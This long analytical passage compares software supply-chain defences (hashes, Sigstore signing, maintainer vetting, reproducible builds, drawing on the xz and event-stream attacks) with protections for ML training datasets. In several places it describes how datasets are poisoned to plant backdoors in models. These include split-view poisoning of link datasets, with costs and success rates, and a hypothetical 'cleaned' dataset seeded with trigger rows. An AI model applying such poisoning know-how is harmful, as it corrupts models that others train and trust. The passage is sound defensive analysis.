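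Traceability means being able to list everything that went into an artifact and everything that people later made from it. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. It recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software could list those models. Records of which datasets were built from others are no better, so Li and colleagues had to reconstruct their family tree of datasets from papers and blog posts.

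The claim that software's mechanisms don't transfer to datasets is therefore too broad. People can hash a dataset, sign it, compare two versions and go back to the older one, much as they do with code. Predicting what a model will learn from the data is harder. Suppose a new version of the gardening dataset has forty extra rows. A program can find them as easily as it could find forty extra lines of code. A good engineer could usually work out what the lines of code would do, but someone who read and understood the rows would still not know what a particular model would learn from them in combination with thousands of others.

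Code is a little harder to inspect than this contrast suggests. The attackers behind event-stream and xz hid their code in files that nobody could simply read. But once people had decoded those files, they could say exactly what the code did and whom it targeted. Nobody can decode a set of training rows in that way, because the rows may contain no hidden text.

### Putting people and upkeep first

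Przymus and Durieux think xz appealed to the attacker partly because a single developer ran it, with around ten active people in its chat channel. After the discovery, 322 people took part in the project, only five of whom had been active in the final stage of the attack. A long-standing contributor also became its second maintainer. Help on that scale two years earlier would have given Jia Tan much less opportunity. Przymus and Durieux expect critical projects to move towards shared control and steadier funding, and they also want reproducible builds and better security tools.

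In *STAMPing on event-stream*, the software writer Hillel Wayne reached a related conclusion using a method from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. The method treats an accident as a failure of a whole system's controls rather than looking for a single culprit. Most commentators had blamed Dominic Tarr for giving event-stream away, Copay for not checking its dependencies, or npm for not checking what people published. Wayne instead asked why one careless decision by Tarr could do so much damage.

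Copay had about 2,700 dependencies, maintained by very roughly 1,700 people. It used event-stream only indirectly, through the package npm-run-all, which used ps-tree, which in turn used event-stream. Each project's developers could assume that someone else had done the checking, and none could make the others do it. In Wayne's view, telling all these people to be more careful wouldn't have worked, because "you cannot fix things with discipline". A developer who has checked 200 harmless updates won't read the next one closely.

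Developers also have a good reason to install updates quickly, because many updates fix security flaws, but checking them thoroughly takes time. This conflict seems milder for datasets. A table of gardening questions, for example, seldom needs an urgent fix, so its users can keep an old version they have already checked.

Wayne found that people had contacted npm's support staff about the malicious code by 22 November 2018 at the latest, and probably on the 20th, but npm's security team didn't hear about it until the 26th. Wayne's account of npm's response may also explain the delay. The official instructions for reporting a malicious package were scattered and contradictory, so the warnings may have gone to the wrong people. If so, one clearly advertised address could have saved several days with almost no effort.

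The two analyses share the claim that a defence works only if somebody has the time, the authority and a reason to use it. This is narrower and more convincing than the claim that people matter more than tools. Neither analysis goes quite that far, and Wayne's list of weaknesses includes technical ones, such as the freedom of any JavaScript package to read files and contact outside servers.

The closest counterpart for datasets is stewardship. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets for recognising faces and people. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, they recommended that many different people share responsibility for a dataset throughout its life. Narayanan gave more concrete advice in Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, which concerns a proposed American service for academic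 researchers. It recommends that the service let a dataset's creators contact its users, give people somewhere to report problems, and look more closely at anyone who wants to publish a new dataset based on an old one. Creators had withdrawn prominent datasets without any way of telling the people who had already downloaded them.

Narayanan was worried about privacy and misuse, such as the surveillance of ethnic minorities, not poisoning. Even so, someone who found poisoned rows would need the same list of users to warn. Funding is a more serious problem. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) calls stewardship noble but predicts that stewards will struggle to get funding and recognition, since academics get credit mainly for new results. GAIA's maintainer did not even have time to convert it to a new format. Even a well-funded steward would depend on somebody noticing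 the poisoned rows, which are harder to notice than a slow login.

### What the disagreement depends on

Many of these proposals are compatible, and a hub could adopt several of them at once. Which ones deserve the most effort depends on some questions of fact:

- How often do attackers change a dataset after its author has released it? Signatures and public logs can expose a swapped file, but if the bad rows were there from the start, a signature will only confirm that they are the author's.
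- Can maintainers tell a patient attacker from a helpful newcomer, and do most datasets have anyone in a position to try?
- How much of the process that produced a dataset or a model can a stranger repeat? Cesarano and Monperrus's objection loses force with every step that others can check for themselves.
- Can a scanner or a careful reader find poisoned rows before training? If a few ordinary-looking rows are enough to plant a backdoor, knowing exactly which file one has is little comfort.
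- Once somebody raises the alarm, can anyone find the other copies of the dataset and the models that developers have trained on it? A quick response is worth much less if most of them are out of reach.

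## Hashes and signatures

Programs and datasets are both strings of bytes, so hashes and signatures work on both. They protect users against anyone who changes a file after its author has released it.

### What a matching hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma in one answer gives a completely different one. It is extremely hard to construct a second file with the same hash.

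Suppose the gardening dataset's author publishes its hash on her own website. Someone who downloads the dataset from a hub can hash the copy and compare the two hashes. If they match, the user has exactly the file that she hashed, though that file may still be bad. The hash has to reach the user by a different route from the file, because an attacker who can replace the dataset on the hub can usually replace a hash published next to it.

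### Datasets made of links

Hashes protect datasets most clearly against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired web address and changes the picture there. LAION-400M, one of the datasets exposed to this attack, lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million pictures. Storing the pictures themselves would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated the cost of the attack in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 41,000 pictures, or the same share of COYO-700M, a larger dataset of links. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, domains hosting 0.1%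 of its pictures were already on sale for less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers also wanted to know whether people still downloaded these datasets from the original addresses. They bought some of the expired domains, returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Replacing a tiny share of a dataset's images can be enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image. On a private copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. They left the captions alone because a real attacker couldn't change them. They tried to make the model mislabel one particular image and succeeded 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe, which worked more than 90% of the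 time. They also looked for signs that anyone had already attacked LAION-400M or CC3M, an older dataset of links, in this way and found none.

The researchers propose publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image next to its URL. Six of the datasets they studied, including LAION-400M and CC3M, now come with such hashes. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged.

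Adoption has been patchy, though. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Two older datasets of faces did, but hashes only help if someone checks them, and only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could do so.

The check also throws away a lot of good data. Websites resize, crop and recompress pictures for ordinary reasons, and each of these edits changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched. Requiring a match would discard about 62% of the pictures still available, nearly all of them presumably harmless. A perceptual hash, which is meant to stay the same when a picture changes slightly, would save many of these, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to fool it. Instruction datasets mostly avoid this problem, because the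 hub stores the rows themselves and users download them unaltered.

Hashes can't stop well-timed edits to Wikipedia, but a delay can help. Carlini and colleagues estimate that holding each article for a day instead of five minutes before finalising the copy would give Wikipedia's editors time to undo 90% of vandalism instead of 50%.

### Signatures and the public log

The hash remedy assumes that the maintainers are honest and that nobody has tampered with their list of addresses and hashes. A signature helps users detect tampering. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. The signer's computer uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. An attacker who changes the file can compute a new hash but can't sign it without the private key.

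Users then need to know that the public key really belongs to the author, and for decades this was the weak point. People lost their keys, let them expire or never published them where others could find them. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, gets round this by using each key only once. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the usual steps:

1. The author's computer creates a new pair of keys for this one release.
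2. The author logs in to an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft, to prove control of an identity such as an email address.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The certificate typically lasts about ten minutes.
4. The author's computer hashes the release and signs the hash with the private key.
5. It sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, which returns a proof that the log contains the new entry.
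6. The author publishes the release together with this evidence, and no longer needs the private key.

A thief who finds the private key the next day can't do much with it, because the certificate has expired. Users can still check the old signature years later, since they have evidence that the author made it while the certificate was valid.

If an attacker breaks into the gardening author's account and signs a poisoned version of her dataset, the log reveals it, even if only one company receives that version. This works only if the company's software requires a log entry and the author checks the log or uses a service that checks it for her. Carlini and colleagues want similar logs for datasets of links, so that someone who breaks into a maintainer's account can't secretly give different lists to different users.

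Users also have to know whose signature to expect. Maruseac and colleagues give commands for checking a model with Sigstore, and these require the user to type in the signer's identity. Someone who publishes an imitation of the gardening dataset under a look-alike name can sign it with their own Google account, and the signature will be valid.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) also points out that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which registry distributed it. If a publisher uploads the same signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical. This is a gap for a company that wants its software to come only from its own private registry. For datasets, having a signature that isn't tied to a registry is mostly convenient, because people copy datasets from place to place and can check an exact copy wherever they find it.

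### Proving that a row was in the training data

Rekor uses a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, to prove that it contains an entry. The training data summary that Meiklejohn and colleagues propose also uses a Merkle tree, and the developer publishes the single hash at the top.

For example, suppose a dataset has four rows, about shade, slugs, compost and marmalade, and their hashes are 17, 42, 85 and 63. Real hashes are much longer and real hash functions are much more complicated, but this simplified example combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3, adding the right one, and keeping the last two digits.

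- Shade and slugs: 3 × 17 + 42 = 93, which gives 93.
- Compost and marmalade: 3 × 85 + 63 = 318, which gives 18.
- The two results together: 3 × 93 + 18 = 297, which gives 97.

The developer publishes 97 alongside the model. Months later, somebody discovers that the marmalade row is poisoned and asks whether the model learned from it. The developer replies with two numbers, 85 and 93. The person asking hashes their copy of the marmalade row to get 63, then works up the tree: 3 × 85 + 63 gives 18, and 3 × 93 + 18 gives 97. That matches the published number, so the row was in the tree. A row with the hash 64 would have led to 98. With this toy rule a cheat could easily find other numbers that lead to 97, but with SHA-256 that isn't practical.

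The person asking never sees the other three rows, and the proof stays short as the dataset grows. It needs two extra hashes for a dataset of four rows and about 27 for one of 100 million.

Developers will often want to prove that a row was *not* in the data. The tree keeps its entries in a fixed order, like words in a dictionary, so the developer can show that the place where the row would go is empty. To protect the rest of the data, the full proposal uses a secret key to determine where each row goes, in a way that outsiders can verify, so the order reveals nothing about the contents. The developer also mixes a random number into each row's hash, because otherwise someone could guess a neighbouring row's contents, hash the guess and see whether it matched. In tests with 100 million entries, making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

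The proof covers only exact copies, which is a serious weakness because people often rework datasets before training on them. Reformatting changes a row's hash, so a developer who had trained on a reworked dataset, as the TRIM researchers did with Dolly, could truthfully prove that the original row was absent. Anyone tracing poisoned rows would have to ask about every version in circulation. The proof also doesn't show that the developer trained on the rows in the tree.

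### Who actually signs

For years PyPI accepted signatures made with PGP, an older system in which people manage their own long-term keys. On 23 May 2023, it announced that it would ignore any new signatures (PyPI, 2023). According to the forum post *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, hardly anybody had used the feature, and nearly two-thirds of the previous year's signatures came from keys that nobody could meaningfully validate. One commenter objected that PyPI's administrators had put people off using the feature by talking for years about removing it.

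Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared PyPI with Maven Central (for Java packages), Docker Hub (for ready-to-run bundles of software) and the models on Hugging Face. They found these rates for 2023:

| Registry | Policy on signing | Share signed | Share of signatures valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Compulsory since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
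| Docker Hub | Optional, with its own signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Optional until removed in May | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face models | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Hugging Face lets people sign each commit to a repository. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that under 2% of models use this. The share of individual commits that are signed is much lower. Of 2.02 million commits to the models in the comparison, about 1,240 had signatures, and only 296 of those were valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues couldn't find out why the other signatures failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys. They did not count datasets.

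Requiring signatures plainly works, at least for getting people to sign, but fear of attacks doesn't seem to have the same effect. The SolarWinds attack of December 2020, one of the largest ever on a software supply chain, had no discernible effect on signing in any of these registries. Much of the difficulty seems to be getting started. Outside Maven, a release was about 40 times as likely to have a signature if an earlier release of the same package had one.

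PyPI's second attempt has gone much better. According to Sigstore, PyPI adopted its attestations in November 2024. As Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains, a PyPI attestation uses a short-lived key to tie a file's name and hash to the place that produced it, such as a GitHub repository. Willison's *PyPI now supports digital attestations* gives an example from his package, llm. He had published a new version the night before through PyPI's "trusted publishing" system, which lets an automated workflow upload files without a long-lived password. The package's PyPI page already listed the workflow, its repository, the file's hash and the number of the entry in Sigstore's log.

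According to PyPI, 17% of all uploads in 2025 included an attestation, far more than 0.2%. Trusted publishing accounted for just over 20% of the files uploaded that year, so attestations seem to have spread largely because maintainers were already using a system that made them easy. Hugging Face could make signing datasets equally easy, since its users have to log in to upload.

The tools for signing models could already do much of this. The OpenSSF format lists files with their hashes and adds one signature over the whole list, which can include datasets, according to Maruseac and colleagues. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the format's developers had built it into NVIDIA's model hub, NGC, and Google's Kaggle by July 2025, but those projects concerned models.

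A few people have signed datasets on Hugging Face. The *priorart package index* holds a search index rather than training examples, and its companion program checks a Sigstore signature and the signer's identity before reading the data. It had 21 downloads in a month. Attestrum's *wikitext-103-sealed* is a signed copy of a well-known collection of text, and had no likes. These are experiments, and there is little sign of routine use.

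Datasets also raise a practical problem that models don't, because training programs often mix and shuffle rows from several datasets. The hash of a whole file then no longer corresponds to the data the program is about to use. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a research prototype that gives every row its own hash. It checks the data as it reaches the GPU, the chip that does most of the computation in training, so it would also detect tampering with files on the user's own disk. For datasets, the checks ran up to 180 times faster on the GPU than on an ordinary processor.

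### What a signature on a dataset is worth

A publisher can sign a dataset that contains marmalade rows, just as Jia Tan signed the malicious xz archives. Signing more detailed claims doesn't solve this problem. Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, describes signed claims about how someone produced a model or how it scored on a test. A publisher could likewise sign a claim that a dataset contains no poisoned rows, and users could then verify from the signature that the publisher made the claim, but not that it is true.

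Such proof still makes it harder for a publisher to disown a signed dataset after somebody finds poison in it, and investigators can search the log for everything else that the same identity has signed. This deters an organisation with a reputation to lose, such as Databricks, more than somebody known only by a name, such as "Jia Tan". Signatures therefore offer more reassurance about datasets from established organisations than about those from strangers, provided that the organisations protect their accounts.

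The stronger argument for signing datasets is that it exposes substitution. A table with forty swapped rows still loads normally, so a failed signature check may be the only warning before training.

This protection lasts only until somebody edits the data. Databricks' signature on Dolly would cover the file it released, but not the reworked version that TRIM used. To extend the protection, the team that reworked Dolly would have to sign its own version and record exactly which signed file it started from. Without such records, a signature on the original would be of little use to many people who train on its rows.

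## Vetting the people who maintain packages and datasets

A signature shows which account approved a release, so it is only as reliable as the person using that account. "Maintainer vetting" can mean checking that nobody has stolen an honest maintainer's account, or checking that the maintainer is honest. Preventing theft mostly means protecting passwords and other secrets, and package registries have made real progress on it. Judging a stranger's honesty is much harder, and the xz and event-stream projects failed at it.

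### Stolen accounts

If the gardening dataset's author types her password into a fake login page, the thief who built it can log in as her and replace the dataset. Two-factor login also requires proof such as a code, often six digits from an app on her phone, so the password alone isn't enough. A more careful thief builds a page that also asks for the code and passes both to the real site before the code expires. Passkeys and hardware security keys prevent this because they work only with the web address where the user registered them.

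According to PyPI, more than 52% of its active users had a second factor that a fake login page can't capture by the end of 2025. PyPI also started asking people who still use codes as their second factor to confirm their logins by email, a reasonable precaution given that year's widespread phishing attack on its users.

Two-factor login doesn't protect uploads by programs, which can't read codes off a phone. These programs use an access token, a long secret string that replaces the login. Anyone who has the token can do whatever it permits. Developers paste tokens into scripts and publish the scripts by mistake.

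PyPI's *Introducing 'Trusted Publishers'* (2023) announced trusted publishing, which gets rid of the stored token and so leaves no long-lived secret to steal. The maintainer of tidetable tells PyPI once that releases come from a particular workflow, a series of automatic steps that GitHub runs for a particular repository. Whenever the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived signed statement that identifies the repository and workflow. If the statement matches the maintainer's instructions, PyPI grants temporary permission to upload.

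More than 50,000 projects had voluntarily adopted trusted publishing by the end of 2025, though PyPI gained more than twice as many new projects in that year alone. One limit of trusted publishing is that anyone who can change the workflow can publish through it. The npm registry now partly addresses this with staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it. According to npm's *Trusted publishers*, staged publishing has been the default for new trusted-publishing arrangements since 3 September 2026.

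### What dataset hubs require

In November 2023 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for strings that looked like Hugging Face tokens, then used Hugging Face's own software to check which still worked (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). He found 1,681 working tokens, the figure Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. Tokens belonging to 655 users allowed changes as well as downloads, and with these he could have altered 14 datasets, each downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month. To show that the access was real, he created an empty model repository called "test" under Meta's name.

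Many of the owners, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, cancelled their tokens on the day he told them. The episode is now three years old, and it showed only what a thief could have done. Still, using a stolen token would have been a much easier way to poison a popular dataset than spending two years contributing helpful patches.

Hugging Face has since improved its protections but leaves many of them to the user. Its *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes tokens that work only for chosen repositories, so that a leak does less damage. People may "choose to enable" two-factor login, according to its *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)*. An organisation can make two-factor login compulsory for its members, but Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lists this among the features of its Team and Enterprise plans. GitHub is stricter. It began requiring two-factor login from everyone who contributes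 code there in March 2023, according to its *Requiring two-factor authentication in your organization*.

Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), a notice from June, introduced a way to publish without tokens, modelled on the systems PyPI and npm already had. Although the title mentions only models, the system works for Hugging Face repositories generally. It will help most with datasets that a program rebuilds regularly. Someone who uploads a homemade table of gardening questions by hand has no release workflow for the hub to recognise, so a security key matters more for her.

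An attacker needs the same access to replace rows in a dataset as to replace code in a package, so the same access controls protect against both.

### When the maintainer is the attacker

The previous maintainers gave Jia Tan and right9ctrl maintainer rights, and neither broke into anyone's account. Two-factor login would not have stopped Jia Tan, because it only protects an account from people other than its owner. Trusted publishing would have inconvenienced Jia Tan, who built the malicious archive by hand, but a maintainer can usually edit the release workflow too.

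One remedy that Lins and colleagues consider is a rule that nobody can merge a change until a second authorised person has approved it. This would at least have slowed the xz attacker. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, found that Jia Tan had merged 24 of their own pull requests without anyone else's review. (A pull request is a proposed change that other people can inspect before it becomes part of the project.)

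A reviewer can only judge the code they are shown. The script that unpacked the xz backdoor was never in the repository, and event-stream's new dependency was harmless when it was added.

Reviewers also miss problems in code they can read. In November 2021 Jia Tan proposed a change to another project, libarchive, that replaced a safe way of printing text with a less safe one. The project approved and merged it. Lins and colleagues call the change suspicious but don't know whether it was connected to the xz plan, and this kind of uncertainty makes reviewing harder. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) records that participants at a meeting on government software thought the best way to write a malicious change was to copy a textbook mistake from a public catalogue of common security flaws, because the author could apologise for the bug if anyone noticed. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports a similar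 view from an industry meeting a few months earlier, that people can infer the intent behind a change only from its results.

Identity checks avoid that problem by verifying the person. Before Debian accepts a new package maintainer's key, existing maintainers meet the newcomer and inspect physical proof of identity. Lins and colleagues suggest that other projects could use the European Union's digital identification system when they promote a contributor to maintainer. Some organisations already check the identity of every maintainer whose open-source work they use, according to the record of the government meeting.

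Identity checks might have deterred right9ctrl, who probably wouldn't have wanted to steal Bitcoin under their real name. They would have been less reliable against the group that many people suspect was behind Jia Tan. Lins and colleagues point out that attackers can steal identities, fool the authority that issues them, or bribe or blackmail someone with genuine papers. Identity checks can also harm honest people. Someone who maintains privacy software that their government dislikes may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

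The Tor network, which hides its users' locations, relies on personal acquaintance instead. A few hand-picked people, known to the community, run the servers that decide which computers belong to the network. A majority of those servers must agree, which makes a single dishonest operator much less dangerous. This approach needs a community whose members know one another, and neither Collin nor Tarr had one around their packages.

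### Looking for suspicious behaviour

Even if nobody can read a contributor's intentions, a program might be able to spot unusual patterns in their behavior. Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) tried this on xz in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*. They collected the project's code changes, public issues and mailing-list messages from 2008 to 2025, and compared Jia Tan with Lasse Collin.

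The researchers found that between January 2022 and June 2024, Jia Tan changed an average of about 132 lines each time a commit touched a file, compared with about 47 for Collin. They also used records of who had worked on which files to measure Jia Tan's influence over the project's files, which peaked around the time of the malicious changes. Some of those changes came at unusual hours. When the researchers grouped Jia Tan's writing by features such as sentence length and punctuation, two groups fitted best, which could mean that two people shared the account.

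The evidence is weaker than this list makes it look. The researchers knew who the attacker was before they started, and their main comparison was with one other person. Jia Tan had also submitted harmless code at odd hours. The writing-style result is especially doubtful, because the method compares ways of splitting texts into groups and so can't conclude that all the texts belong to one group. The paper also gives no comparable result for an honest developer. Welsh and colleagues present the work as a research vision, leave the alarm thresholds to later work, and don't report how many honest people their approach would flag.

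Nealon's study comes closer to answering that. It covers xz and 19 other projects, most of them similarly humble but essential, and 1,996 people who had submitted pull requests to them. Nealon first identified 40 people who had merged their own work without review. Of these, 19 had done so within two years of their first contribution. Nealon then removed some odd cases in the records and anyone who had first contributed more than four years earlier, which left four people, including Jia Tan.

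The other three were honest, as far as Nealon could tell. One had recently taken over a project after meeting the previous maintainer in person. Another had contributed for years under an email address that wasn't linked to their current account. The third used an email address from the same company as the project's maintainer.

A separate search looked for people who had written more than 5% of a project's commits but had been present for less than 20% of its history. It also returned Jia Tan and three honest contributors, one of whom had appeared in the search for unreviewed work.

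The criteria falsely flagged three of 1,996 people. At that rate, a search of 100,000 contributors would flag about 150 honest ones, and if there were one attacker like Jia Tan among the contributors, investigators would have to clear all those people to find him. The true rate could well be higher, because Nealon chose the criteria from accounts of the xz attack and adjusted them on the same data. An attacker who knew the rules could also wait 25 months before merging anything alone, or get an accomplice to approve each change.

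The false alarms also tend to fall on the people struggling projects most need. The honest contributor whom both searches flagged was, like right9ctrl, a newcomer who quickly took over from the previous maintainer. Przymus and Durieux make the same point about Jia Tan, whose behaviour was hard to distinguish from that of a skilled enthusiast. They also expect language models to make it easier to produce believable contributions and build false credibility. Among other measures, they suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that nobody earns a reputation by running a spelling checker.

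Such a detector may still be worth running on a few critical projects, where somebody has time to investigate four names. Nealon sensibly advises investigators not to presume malice, since honest people use pseudonyms too. Requiring newcomers to pass the detector's check before contributing would probably drive away far more helpers than attackers.

### Datasets without gatekeepers

All of these checks depend on one project member deciding whether to trust another, but many datasets don't have more than one person working on them. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) examined 65,761 dataset repositories on Hugging Face in October 2023. At least three-quarters had no more than one person committing changes, and the average was 1.13. In 91% of the repositories, nobody had ever started a discussion.

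These averages include many datasets that hardly anyone uses. About 70% showed no downloads, and popular datasets may well get more attention. The hub has also grown a great deal since then. The study didn't count pull requests or reviews separately, and there seems to be no published measurement of how often a second person checks a change to a dataset before users receive it.

The best recent comparison, *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026), covers models rather than datasets. It compared about 1.4 million software repositories on GitHub with a similar number of model repositories on Hugging Face, and found that 98.91% of the people contributing to the models belonged to the organisation that published them or worked for Hugging Face. People who used a model mostly adapted it for themselves instead of sending improvements back. Datasets may follow the same pattern, since their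 users also tend to publish reworked copies.

That pattern would make an attack like the one on xz harder, because a stranger seldom gets the chance to become a trusted contributor to somebody else's dataset. But an attacker could instead download a popular instruction dataset, correct a few hundred real mistakes, add the marmalade rows and publish the result as a cleaned version. People want cleaned versions, and many honest ones exist. Jia Tan spent more than a year earning the right to release xz, whereas this attacker needs only a new account and perhaps a week of work. Nealon's searches wouldn't catch this attacker, because someone who has made every change to a repository since it began has not risen suspiciously fast.

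The attacker still has to persuade people to use the dataset, which most publishers of new datasets fail to do. Each user, rather than a maintainer, therefore has to decide whether to trust the publisher, and may know nothing about them except a username. Identity checks could help if hubs showed users which publishers had passed. They would at least make it harder for one person to publish poisoned data under many names.

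Review is more useful for datasets that several people already maintain together. They can already use pull requests to review changes. *The Hugging Face Workflow*, a guide for members of the research centre ABC Center, tells them to propose changes this way, although it adds that pull requests are "not their focus" at Hugging Face. A reviewer of the gardening dataset could ask where forty new rows came from, who wrote them and why several mention marmalade. These questions might deter someone who planned to slip in careless or stolen material, but it is unknown whether they would catch deliberate poisoning.

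Protections against account theft work almost the same way for datasets as for software packages, so hubs could reasonably require two-factor login from anyone who publishes a widely used dataset. The case for reviewing changes to datasets rests on an analogy with code review, which isn't encouraging because code reviewers have missed malicious changes. An experiment could largely settle whether such review works. With the agreement of several dataset teams, researchers could submit a mixture of ordinary changes and changes containing harmless planted triggers, without telling the reviewers which were which. They would record how many planted changes the reviewers caught, how many ordinary ones they rejected and how long each review took. Then they would train models on the versions that got through and test which models responded to the triggers.

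## Reproducible builds, and what rebuilding a dataset or model would prove

Reviewing every change in a repository doesn't protect users who download a file that somebody built elsewhere. If the build is reproducible, anyone can check that file by repeating the build with the same source, tools and dependencies, which gives exactly the same output.

### How rebuilding exposes tampering

Suppose an attacker breaks into the server that turns a program's source code into the finished file. The attacker leaves the public source alone but makes the server add a few lines that steal passwords, and the server signs the file as usual. If the build is reproducible, three strangers can each download the source, repeat the build and hash the result. Their hashes will match one another but not the hash of the published file, which reveals the tampering even if nobody has found or understood the malicious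 code. To avoid detection, the attacker would have had to break into their machines too.

*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) traces the practice's recent growth to people with money or privacy at stake. Developers made Bitcoin Core reproducible in 2011 so that users could be sure nobody had altered it to steal their coins. The Tor Browser followed in 2013, the same year Debian's developers took up the idea. Of 422 documented causes of mismatches between builds, 30% were timestamps, which change the output whenever a program records when it was compiled. Another 17% involved randomness, and 16% came from file paths.

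Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, tested reproducible builds on Nixpkgs, a very large collection of open-source packages. Many people in the industry had doubted that they could work at that scale. The study covered 17 snapshots of Nixpkgs from 2017 to 2023 and compared the results of 709,816 builds with the files Nixpkgs had originally distributed. Depending on the snapshot, between 69% and 91% of packages matched exactly, and the share generally rose over time. More than 99% at least built successfully.

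Packages easily lost reproducibility and often regained it by accident. In June 2020, a change in pip cut the share of reproducible Python packages to 6%, but the share was above 98% by April 2023. Of 100 randomly chosen fixes the researchers examined, 93 didn't mention reproducibility. Usually a developer had just updated the package.

Somebody also has to do the rebuilding. Drexel and colleagues set up an independent verifier for Arch Linux, another distribution, on a refurbished PC that checked for new packages every five minutes. They report no attacks, but the verifier found a mistake in 16 packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites. A packaging script changed the version number after using the old one to choose a dependency, so the official packages didn't contain what the script specified. A timestamp caused another mismatch, in a program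 that updates firmware.

These finds were worthwhile, but they also show why a mismatch is only weak evidence of an attack. In November 2023, only 75.8% of Arch's packages were reproducible, so a mismatch caused by a real attack could easily have been mistaken for a harmless one, such as a different timestamp. An attack would have been easier to notice in Debian, where 95.2% were reproducible. Few users of either would have benefited, because package managers don't normally require matching results from several independent builders before installing a package. Malka and colleagues say that, with few exceptions, the infrastructure for this doesn't exist yet.

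### Why an ordinary rebuild would have missed xz

The xz package was reproducible in all 17 of those snapshots, but this would not have helped in 2024. A distribution rebuilds a package from its usual source, which for xz was the archive Jia Tan had made. Anyone who repeated the build should have compiled the same hidden code into the library and got a matching hash. The match would have proved that the library came from the archive, but not that the archive came from the public repository.

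A developer of NixOS, the Linux distribution based on Nixpkgs, later proposed a way to check this in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025). Malka explains that NixOS had also shipped the malicious version. Its packagers usually prefer the snapshots that GitHub makes automatically from a repository, but they have to build xz before most tools are available. Building it from the repository requires autoconf, a tool that itself depends on xz. They therefore use the release archive, which already contains the scripts that autoconf would generate.

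Those generated scripts also rule out the obvious check, which is to compare the archive with the repository file by file. Malka suggests comparing what the two sources produce instead:

1. Build xz from the release archive, as NixOS already does.
2. Once the other tools are ready, build xz again from GitHub's snapshot, generating the missing scripts afresh.
3. Compare the two copies of liblzma, the library that contained the backdoor.
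4. If they differ, raise an alarm and have a person investigate.

Extra files that don't affect the library make no difference to this test, whereas a script that adds code to the library does.

Malka built the malicious version of xz, 5.6.1, from both the repository and the archive, and the two libraries were identical. The backdoor installed itself only in Debian or Red Hat style builds, so it had stayed dormant on NixOS. Malka then set the variable that the attacker's script checked for and built xz again. The library from the repository was now 210 kilobytes, while the one from the archive was 258 kilobytes and contained extra functions.

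Malka's test came in March 2025, a year after Freund had found the backdoor, and it worked only because Malka knew how to switch the backdoor on. Malka concedes in a footnote that the article's title is "a little bit catchy". The test covered only NixOS, but Debian or Fedora would have been a better choice because their builds did activate the backdoor.

PostgreSQL, the database project Freund works on, has a stricter solution, which is to make the release archive itself reproducible so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository. Comparing the regenerated archive with the published one would have exposed the altered script in xz, even on a system where the backdoor was dormant. However, a project's maintainers have to adopt this practice, and Jia Tan was one of xz's maintainers. The same kind of comparison would also have worked against the event-stream attack, because the malicious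 code in flatmap-stream was in the npm package but not on GitHub.

Neither method helps if the attacker puts everything in the repository. Jia Tan had already hidden the payload there, and could have added the script that unpacked it, at the risk that somebody would read it. The two builds would then have matched. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) makes the same point about malicious commits and dependencies, and offers a tool called Lily to complement rebuilding. Lily feeds a program thousands of automatically generated inputs. It raises an alarm if one of them makes the new version, but not the old one, request an unusual combination of services from the operating system.

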